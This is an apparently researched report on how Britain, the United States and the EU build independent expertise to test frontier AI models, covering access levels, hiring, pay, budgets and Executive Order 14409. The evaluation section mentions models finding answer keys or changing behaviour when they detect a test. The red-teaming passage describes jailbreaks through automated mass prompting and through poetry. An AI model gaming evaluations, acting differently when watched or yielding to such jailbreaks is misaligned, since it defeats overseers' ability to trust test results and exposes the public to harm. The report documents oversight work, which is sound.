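# How governments build independent technical expertise on private AI labs

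## What governments need to know about AI labs

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body whose staff test or supervise such models, partly out of concern that the models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, or could act in ways their makers did not intend. None of these bodies trains a leading model. Their staff come to a model after its makers have worked on it for months, and in Britain and the United States they do so on terms the makers have agreed to.

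### What a lab holds and a government lacks

The most obvious gap in governments' knowledge is about unreleased models. After training a model and before releasing it, a lab tests it, adjusts it and often uses it in-house. Some models are never released. By May 2026 the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A government without an arrangement to test models before release gets access to them no earlier than the public does.

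That delay matters more once labs use their models to build the next ones. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If the institute is right, the models that matter most to a government may be ones that nobody outside the lab has used.

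A lab also keeps records of which sources it used to train a model, which topics it deliberately left out, and what behaviour it rewarded. These records help evaluators interpret test results. For example, if a model does badly on questions about dangerous viruses, the lab may have kept virology papers out of the training data, in which case the model may lack the knowledge. But if the lab only trained the model to decline such questions, the model probably still has the knowledge, and a persistent user may be able to extract it. The model's answers can look the same in both cases, so an evaluator without the records may not be able to tell which applies.

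Labs run their own tests throughout development. They test many more versions than they sell, and have more time to do it than any outsider gets. They publish only some of the results, and only some of their records of incidents in which a model did something it should not have done. Much of what governments know about misbehaving AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) comes from what Anthropic and OpenAI chose to disclose, and an official reading a disclosure cannot tell how many incidents the company left out. In November 2026, Burnham demanded that developers be open about what they know, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

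The lab staff who did the work remember which result surprised them and which internal test they stopped trusting, and much of that is never written down.

### Evaluations and levels of access

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the American centre, is a recent example. Its 600 chemistry questions cover knowledge that serves both harmless and harmful ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The same questions also revealed a weak safeguard, since in most cases the models answered even when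 they had classed a question as potentially dangerous.

Scale keeps the questions private because a model whose training data included them can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The company's head of policy argues that governments need their own tests for this reason. The problem is real, though he has a product to promote. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes a wider range of British evaluations, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on human users.

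How much such a test can establish depends on the access level, meaning how much of a model and its maker the evaluator may see. With the least access, the evaluator sends queries through an interface and reads the replies, as a customer does. These queries are enough to find out how the product responds to ordinary users and to users who try to trick it. They are a poor guide to what the model could do without its safeguards, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have produced what was asked for.

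Testing a version with reduced safeguards avoids that difficulty. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen questions and answers. When these safeguards are weakened or switched off, evaluators can measure what the model is capable of, and so estimate what a criminal would gain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Running the same test on both versions also shows how much the safeguards block. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI such models.

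Many current models write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and labs often hide it from customers or show only a summary. An evaluator who can read it can look for signs that the model found the answer key instead of solving the task, or that it treated the exercise as a test and changed its behaviour. The chain of thought is an incomplete record of the model's computation, so the model may have done either of these things even if the text shows no sign of it.

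An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model can train it further on examples they choose. This lets them test what a determined group could get the model to do with modest extra effort. Fine-tuning also helps distinguish a missing ability from a suppressed one. If a model does a task poorly but does it well after training on a few hundred examples, it probably had the ability from the start.

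Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained model. An evaluator who holds a copy can run tests that the lab cannot watch, and can study the model's internal workings for behaviour that ordinary queries would never trigger. Labs guard their weights because anyone with a copy has the product. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so American officials could download and examine it, but they need the company's consent to do the same with a closed model from California.

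With access to internal documents and staff, governments can investigate the company as well as the model. They can ask why the model behaves as it does, whether the lab's own tests contradicted the published ones, whether the lab has followed its own safety procedures, and what it is training now. The AI Security Institute claims on its website to have some access of this kind, describing it as a privileged view of companies' "development approaches".

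Labs need not open up in exactly this order. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which proposes its own numbered levels, includes some inside information even in the lowest, Access Level 1. At this level, evaluators learn which topics the lab excluded from the training data, which dual-use topics it left in, and what the lab asserts about its internal evaluations, including conflicting results. They would need to see more to check those assertions. The paper treats Level 1 as suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and as the minimum for frontier models (the most capable of their time) under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code sets a higher standard for monitoring after release, which the paper interprets to mean that signatories should give outside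 evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought.

### The public bodies, 2023 to 2026

Britain moved first, and its government was recruiting AI researchers by September 2023. It established the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute had begun testing models before their public release by February 2024, according to its own list of announcements, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its task is to give the government a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. For most of its existence it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Responsibility for it then moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to that office's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, though the institute's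 website still names the department as its parent. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It has no legal power to make them share a model, and only legislation could give it that power, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

The Biden administration established the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024 inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In April 2024 it agreed with the British institute to test models jointly, and late that year the two tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role stayed largely the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted at the time.

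The latest change followed an executive order in late September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties as serving as industry's main contact in the federal government, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, arranges government review of models with strong cyber capabilities, also on a voluntary basis. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) published the same month would establish a similar centre within NIST by statute.

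The EU AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose AI models under a law, the EU AI Act. The European Commission created the office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it in its own department for digital policy. A company may decline to sign the Code of Practice, but the Act still applies to any model it sells in Europe. The Act lets the Commission demand information and, in some circumstances, conduct its own evaluation of a model.

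### Skill, access and authority

A government said to "lack expertise" on AI may lack skill, access, or authority. Without skill, its officials cannot understand the system. Without access, they could understand the system but are not allowed to see it. Without authority, they can see and understand it, but nobody has to act on what they find. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other two. Hiring better researchers does not get them into a lab, and inspectors with a right of entry learn little if they cannot interpret what they see there.

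On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the labs to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. This interrupted the institute's access to new models, though its researchers were as capable as before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is also the interval between Politico's story and the Telegraph's 11 October report of the reversal, so the real gap may have been longer or shorter.

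It is also unclear how much access the institute lost. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but the institute wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be realistic about how long such an arrangement will last.

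CAISI's problem in the summer of 2026 was a lack of authority. Its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the technical facts. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required to listen to them. This account of the decision relies partly on unnamed sources and is hard to verify, though the absence of a legal requirement doesn't depend on those sources.

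Influence can partly substitute for authority, but only while the people in charge are willing to listen. Although UK AISI cannot order a lab to do anything, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities it had found, and none from CAISI, in the safety documents for their 2026 models, according to Transformer. UK AISI's letter of November 2026 also supplied the central warning in a prime minister's appearance before Parliament.

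Voluntary access has a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review period is too short to find the risks. It also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier company and had no provision for publishing the tests.

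There are four main positions on what a government should do. Supporters of a public institute want the state to hire its own researchers and give them enough computing power for serious work. A second group wants the expertise in the security agencies and the White House, close to classified information and decision-makers. A third would draw on universities, contractors and independent testing organisations, arguing that the state cannot recruit enough specialists or keep them for long. A fourth wants legal powers, arguing that expertise doesn't help officials if labs can refuse them access.

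The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether long training in a subject can make up for little direct contact with it. Western governments hoped it could when they trained Soviet specialists, few of whom could visit the Soviet Union freely. The second is whether the experts can stay independent of both the labs they study and the politicians they serve. The third is whether they can keep up with a field in which a model may be out of date within months.

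## The case for hiring researchers into a government institute

When a lab announces that a model is safe to release, it has usually designed the tests, run them and decided which results to publish. Officials without researchers of their own can ask questions about those results, but they cannot repeat the tests, so they have to take the company's word. This is the main argument for a public institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, said "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published by The Indian Express.

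Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, has led the British effort since 2023, first as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute that November. His second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, described the taskforce as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and as a crucial step towards holding the companies to account. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI that autumn and became the institute's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that she worries about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" that must respond to it. On her view, a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear before looking for experts has started too late.

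The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, cites the spring of 2026 as its example of a late start. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. In the days after their release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical US infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos.

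The think tank blames a lack of staff as well as the labs' secrecy. It argues that briefings to officials are rare and sanitised, and that some questions go unanswered because the government lacks the staff to work on them, such as whether the AI systems already running on classified government networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. Companies have little reason to answer that question for the government. The Mythos example is weaker support for hiring, because the infrastructure agency lacked access to the model, and more researchers at CAISI would not by themselves have given it access.

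The British institute's own results are better evidence. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its staff have found that recent Anthropic and OpenAI models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another exercise, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

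People outside government can also break a model's safeguards. Academics in Italy got bomb-making instructions out of a model by writing their requests as poetry. The stronger reason for the state to employ such researchers is that they can work with secret material. The institute draws some of its staff from the intelligence agencies, and it shares part of its research only with certain agencies and companies. An outside academic can show that a model gives out bomb-making instructions, but is less likely to know how close a particular terrorist group already is to having them.

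Even a strong team sees only what the labs let it see. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's claim to have a privileged view of companies' development approaches, unless the companies describe those approaches only in general terms.

### How Britain hired

Britain began with a small team inside the science ministry, £100 million and permission to work differently from the rest of the ministry. In his 2023 report, Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. He also announced the arrival of Leung and of Rumman Chowdhury, who had run a team on machine learning ethics and accountability at Twitter. The taskforce also advertised on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer and a senior software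 engineer, whose job included building tools where off-the-shelf software wasn't good enough. Two years later, the AI Security Institute's recruitment advert *Research Director* (2025) still presented the institute as a cross between a tech start-up and a government body.

Normal civil service hiring was too slow for AI researchers, who expect to go from application to first day in about a week. British law requires departments to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces this rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what they agreed.

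The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The ministry argued that the institute had to start quickly and that no other part of government had people with the necessary skills. The Commission gave the institute "Class Approvals", which let it hire a small number of people without a competition and without the Commission judging each candidate separately. The jobs and the hiring process had to meet certain conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments and raised the number allowed as the institute's reporting improved. Details of the more senior exceptions are public. Other public bodies now use the same arrangement.

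The Commission was describing its own success, and it did not say how many people were hired this way or how long it took. It is therefore unclear whether the institute ever came close to hiring anyone in a week. Such exceptions are also meant to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so they are a poor way to build a permanent staff. The institute also hires through open competition.

Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute send a CV and a short statement, then have a technical interview, a take-home coding test and two to four more interviews, one with a senior member of staff. According to the institute's *Careers* page, candidates do not have to answer in the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, while other staff must meet the usual civil service rules.

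Before starting work, every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic government clearance. The institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check, and some jobs require more than that. These requirements probably limit the benefit of the open nationality policy, because researchers who can't get higher clearance can't do the secret work that is one of the best reasons for having an institute.

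The people hired this way came from AI labs, universities and government. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield are Oxford professors. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute also accepts some people on secondment, a temporary posting from another employer. Staff with lab backgrounds bring knowledge the government lacks, but they may also have a conflict of interest.

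### Pay

The AI Security Institute's salaries are high for the civil service. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers who work on controlling AI agents. The institute will consider paying research directors more. It reaches these salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary. At the lowest of the five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, nearly half of the total. The scale is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs. The employer's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base, so it is worth about £21,600 a year at the top level.

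Labs pay far more. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to the New York Times, which gave no individual figures. Even $2 million is about ten times the institute's usual maximum of $195,000, though the gap is smaller if the package covers several years. Such offers go to the most sought-after people, and an ordinary engineer at a lab earns less. People who own shares in a lab can give up much more. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. He called the choice "expensive" but right.

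In 2023, Hogarth said of the pay gap, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The institute also lets its researchers test unreleased models from several rival companies, while a researcher at OpenAI would not normally see an unreleased model from Anthropic. They can publish, they have plenty of computing power, and they don't have to worry about a product. Hogarth's report acknowledged that prestige and the chance to learn draw researchers to labs. Early access to models from several labs gives the institute's researchers some of the same chance to learn.

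American officials face the same problem. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In its estimates, the Institute for Progress uses the highest ordinary federal salary in Washington, $195,200, which is almost exactly equal to £145,000. It treats this as typical for technical staff and argues that senior researchers would need more, which NIST has special legal authority to pay. Britain's pay scale is therefore unlikely to explain its recruiting advantage over the United States. A bigger budget and steadier political support are more plausible explanations.

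### Training and turnover

Researchers hired from a lab already know how to train and probe a model, but they may know much less about viruses, attacks on power grids or what a minister can do with a finding. Experts hired from cyber security or biology may never have worked with a large language model. The institute gives staff five days a year for learning, an annual stipend for courses and money for conferences. It also expects research directors to develop the junior and mid-level researchers in their teams.

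Evaluators seem to learn mostly on the job. A model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again, so testers have to try different set-ups to find out what the model can do. As the Institute for Progress points out, they then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. They may find that it reached an answer by trying every possibility, or that it failed because the question was faulty. People learn to spot these things by doing many evaluations alongside someone more experienced.

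Institute researchers gain more practice by working with other organisations. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 let British and American staff compare methods on the same models. Outside evaluators have been involved from the start, and by the autumn of 2023 the taskforce had 11 partners. These included Apollo Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems that their owners keep private. According to its careers page, the institute has over 30 partners.

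The institute also builds software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free toolkit for writing and running evaluations. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. A new researcher can take someone else's test, change the solver to give the model better tools, and see how much the score rises. Labs and outside evaluators also use Inspect, so a recruit from one of them may already know it.

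Fellowships could bring in people earlier in their careers. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a charitable foundation for NIST that could use money from industry and philanthropists to pay for large fellowship programmes. In Britain, the 2025 Spending Review set aside £48 million for a programme that funds PhD students in technology, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The October 2026 Budget will pay for a centre in Manchester to train government specialists in AI and cyber security. Both British schemes could give the institute more candidates, though neither is specifically for it.

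There seem to be no public figures for either country's institute on how long staff stay on average or how many have left. In its advert for research directors, the British institute asks them to stay at least 12 months, and some staff call their time there a government "tour of duty". Kratsios used the same phrase for the people he hopes CAISI can recruit. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026).

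More is known about the leaders. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, about three years after joining, and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The American centre's leadership has been much less stable. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and since then the head of NIST has also run the centre.

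High turnover weakens the case for hiring researchers directly. One advantage of a permanent institute is that its staff remember how last year's model behaved and which tests turned out to be misleading. If most of them leave after a year or two, the institute keeps its software and reports but loses much of that knowledge. An institute may still want some turnover, because people who recently left a lab know more about current methods than those who left five years ago.

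### Money and staff in Britain and the United States

Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI, but published estimates of the ratio differ. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In July, Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

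Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan that CAISI had from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Congress also gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. Adding half of the loan makes $15 million. Transformer wrote before the loan ran out at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, and the Associated Press wrote after. The Associated Press may have left the loan out for a different reason, but $10 million is the better figure for November.

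The British institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. This is about $88 million at the exchange rate that CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* used in October. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's ratio, and 8.8 times $10 million, a little more than the Associated Press reported. The Associated Press's ratio implies a budget of about $80 million, so the agency may have used a slightly lower figure or rounded down.

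| Budget | Per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, appropriation only | $10 million | Money from Congress, the same for three years |
| CAISI, with the loan | about $15 million | Adds half of a two-year loan |
| CAISI, White House request for 2027 | $27 million | $11 million base and $16 million for expansion |
| CAISI, Institute for Progress plan | $84 million | Every task in the AI Action Plan |
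| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | Before the October 2026 increase |

The UK's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, and the New York Times put total government backing at £360 million. These sums cover several years, so comparing them with one year of American funding makes the gap look much bigger than it is.

The gap will still grow, because in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not say how many years this money would cover, although it specified three years for the AI Economics Institute's funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which covered the Budget itself, also gave the sum without a period. If the money is also for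 three years and comes on top of the existing £66 million, the institute will have about £106 million a year, roughly 14 times the American appropriation. If the institute spends it all in one year, its budget for that year will nearly triple.

The difference in staff is smaller. Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the British institute, but the institute's August 2025 advert lists 100 in the technical team alone, so the total is probably higher. With about six times the money and three times the people, Britain was spending around twice as much per employee. Some of that presumably goes on computing, contracts and research grants. The institute's careers page also lists priority access to national supercomputers, part of a programme worth over £1.5 billion, so its budget may understate its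 resources.

Both institutes are tiny compared with the companies. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA, over 130 times the British institute's budget. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a government doesn't have to match that spending. But a small budget does limit how many models a public institute can study in depth, and how quickly.

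### The plan for a larger CAISI

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need by listing the tasks the Trump administration had already given it, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and pricing each one. The think tank consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and checked its estimates against staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies.

It priced two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign competition. It could do little to help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and could do everything on the list. The largest item would be $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would go to monitoring the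 field and running evaluations, $10.2 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing in leading researchers. The rest would pay for management and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

The think tank budgets about $350,000 for each member of staff, which is the $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. At that rate, the current $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if the centre spent nothing on computing. The four main items in the larger plan total $52 million, enough for about 150 people.

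Some of its assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could move its engineers to other work. That may hold for some tests, but officials learn little from a test once every new model passes it, and the centre would have to build a harder one. Computing is budgeted at only 8% of the sum for staff and overheads, which could be too little if testers want to run agents for days at a time. Both problems would raise the cost.

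The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That looks high, because British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending about $7 trillion, which would make the equivalent of £66 million around $350 million. The think tank presumably used a larger figure for Britain's spending on this work or a narrower definition of government spending. Even $350 million is over 20 times what CAISI had in 2026, so the comparison still supports the think tank's case.

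There is some agreement in Washington that CAISI needs more funding. Kratsios told Congress it could "certainly benefit from more resources", and the White House has asked for $27 million for 2027, close to what the limited version would cost. It prepared that request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Bills in Congress would authorise between $20 million and $100 million. The administration could also act without Congress, since NIST's leaders have considerable freedom in how they spend about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Money moved this way would have to come from other NIST laboratories, and a later director could move it back.

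### The Office of Technology Assessment

Critics can still object that such a body is expensive to staff and easy to close. The United States has already closed one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. The office had a permanent staff of fewer than 200, brought in outside specialists for individual studies, and produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it so that neither party could control it.

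After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they set out to cut Congress's own spending and ended the office's funding. The office closed in September 1995, though Congress never repealed the law that established it. Its opponents argued that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the same work. Its budget was a little over $20 million a year, or more than $40 million in today's money, which is well above CAISI's current budget.

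The loss proved hard to reverse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 but didn't open a dedicated science and technology team until 2019, long after the original staff had found other work. An AI institute that closed could lose its people faster, because many could move to a lab for several times the pay.

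The Institute for Progress responds to concerns about cost by noting that its full plan would cost about as much as a single F-35 fighter jet. That shows the United States can afford the centre, but not that it would be worth the money. A better argument is that some of the work has no obvious substitute. The Office of Technology Assessment mostly analysed information that universities and think tanks could also obtain. CAISI tests unreleased models and can draw on classified information, and few other organisations can do both.

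Supporters want Congress to establish CAISI by law to reduce the risk of closure. Transformer argues that this would protect the centre from a hostile administration and might help it attract staff. A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or change its purpose, but it would not stop Congress from withdrawing the centre's funding. Congress did this to the Office of Technology Assessment, even though the office had been established by law, had a board from both parties and had two decades of work behind it.

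Political support matters more than legal form, and the British institute has had plenty of it. It has no founding statute, yet it has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, and its funding has grown. Sunak's Conservative government created it, Keir Starmer's Labour government gave it £240 million, and Andy Burnham's added £120 million. CAISI also survived a change of governing party and still tests models, but it lost two directors in 2026 and has not been allowed to publish its assessments since June.

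## The case for putting the expertise in security agencies and the White House

In June 2026 the Trump administration gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of judging whether a new model is dangerously good at hacking. The NSA spies on foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer networks and protects the US government's most sensitive systems. CAISI got a smaller role, and over the following months its staff also moved closer to the White House.

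### What security agencies know

The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a one-page summary of the administration's policy, warned of systems that can find unknown flaws in software, write code to exploit them and run complex attacks with little human help. An evaluator can measure these skills on a practice network, as UK AISI does. It is harder to judge how much harm they would do outside the laboratory, because that depends on which flaws attackers already know about, which networks they are already inside, and which old systems are still in use. The NSA's staff study these things every day. A flaw in an obscure program may hardly matter, while a similar flaw in the software that runs power stations could be an emergency. CAISI's researchers would probably have to ask another agency which kind they were looking at.

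The NSA also has cleared specialists and secure computers, so it can test a model on secret material without first building a facility. The Institute for Progress wants someone to examine the AI systems on classified networks, which few outsiders are allowed to do.

In late 2026, American AI companies told the government that they had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The NSA, the National Cyber Director's office in the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the discoveries with the companies. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they concluded in a joint statement on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but urged companies and agencies to upgrade their systems faster. The NSA makes and breaks codes, and it knows which ones protect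 government secrets. Academic mathematicians could have checked the discoveries, but not how much the government depends on the affected codes. They also cannot check the agencies' conclusion, because the statement did not name the affected systems.

Three days after the executive order, President Trump also signed a memorandum that called for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies, and told the agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The security work could include joint testing and research with the companies, according to the Congressional Research Service, and would run partly through the NSA's AI Security Center. Such projects would give the agency's staff regular contact with lab engineers, which evaluators don't get if they only send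 queries to a finished model.

The same memorandum weakens the NSA's claim to be a neutral judge, because it directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore has an interest in getting powerful models early and using them, including for its own hacking. That interest may sometimes conflict with its job of assessing the danger these models pose to everyone else.

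Hiring is also a problem. The NSA takes only American citizens who pass its security vetting, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models. Its staff can publish little of their work, so the agency may struggle to attract researchers who choose UK AISI over a lab. Its existing specialists know computer networks well but may not know how to get the best performance out of a language model or tell when one is hiding what it can do.

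### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computer systems against attack. Section 3 sets out how the government is to examine new models.

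| Step | Who acts | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified test of cyber capability | The Treasury, the NSA (for the Department of War) and CISA (for Homeland Security) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST (for Commerce) |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War |
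| Find out whether a particular model is covered | The developer, if it wishes, with "the Federal Government" | Not specified |
| Give the government early access | The developer, if it wishes, for up to 30 days | Not specified |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Not specified |

NIST, CAISI's parent, helps build the test, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it when setting the threshold. Even that role may have been added late. An earlier draft gave the job of building the test to the Commerce Secretary without mentioning NIST, and the final version required the secretary to work through NIST's director, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

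It is less clear who decides whether a particular model is covered. Most readers think the NSA's director does, though the wording supports this only loosely. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, not a civilian body such as NIST, and Washington Technology also describes the NSA as judging which systems meet the threshold. But the sentence that lets the director make "such a determination" directly follows a clause about where to set the threshold, and the later clause on individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". In practice, the agency that sets a secret threshold will probably also apply it, since few others will know what it is.

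The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which would usually be earlier than the public release date that news reports often use. A lab could give the government access first, then selected companies, then everyone else. Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab could offer three and stay within the order's terms. The access is to the model itself. The order does not mention weights, training records or interviews with staff, although the Congressional Research Service thinks companies taking part could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests.

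The order's trusted partners are meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A power company that gets a new model before criminals do has time to find and fix the flaws in its own systems, but even CISA had to wait for access to Mythos. The order also tells the Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws and decides which to fix first. It directs CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools and in some cases the models themselves. A civilian testing centre could find the same flaws but would have to pass them to someone else to fix. However, the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service could not establish how the government would pay for the clearinghouse.

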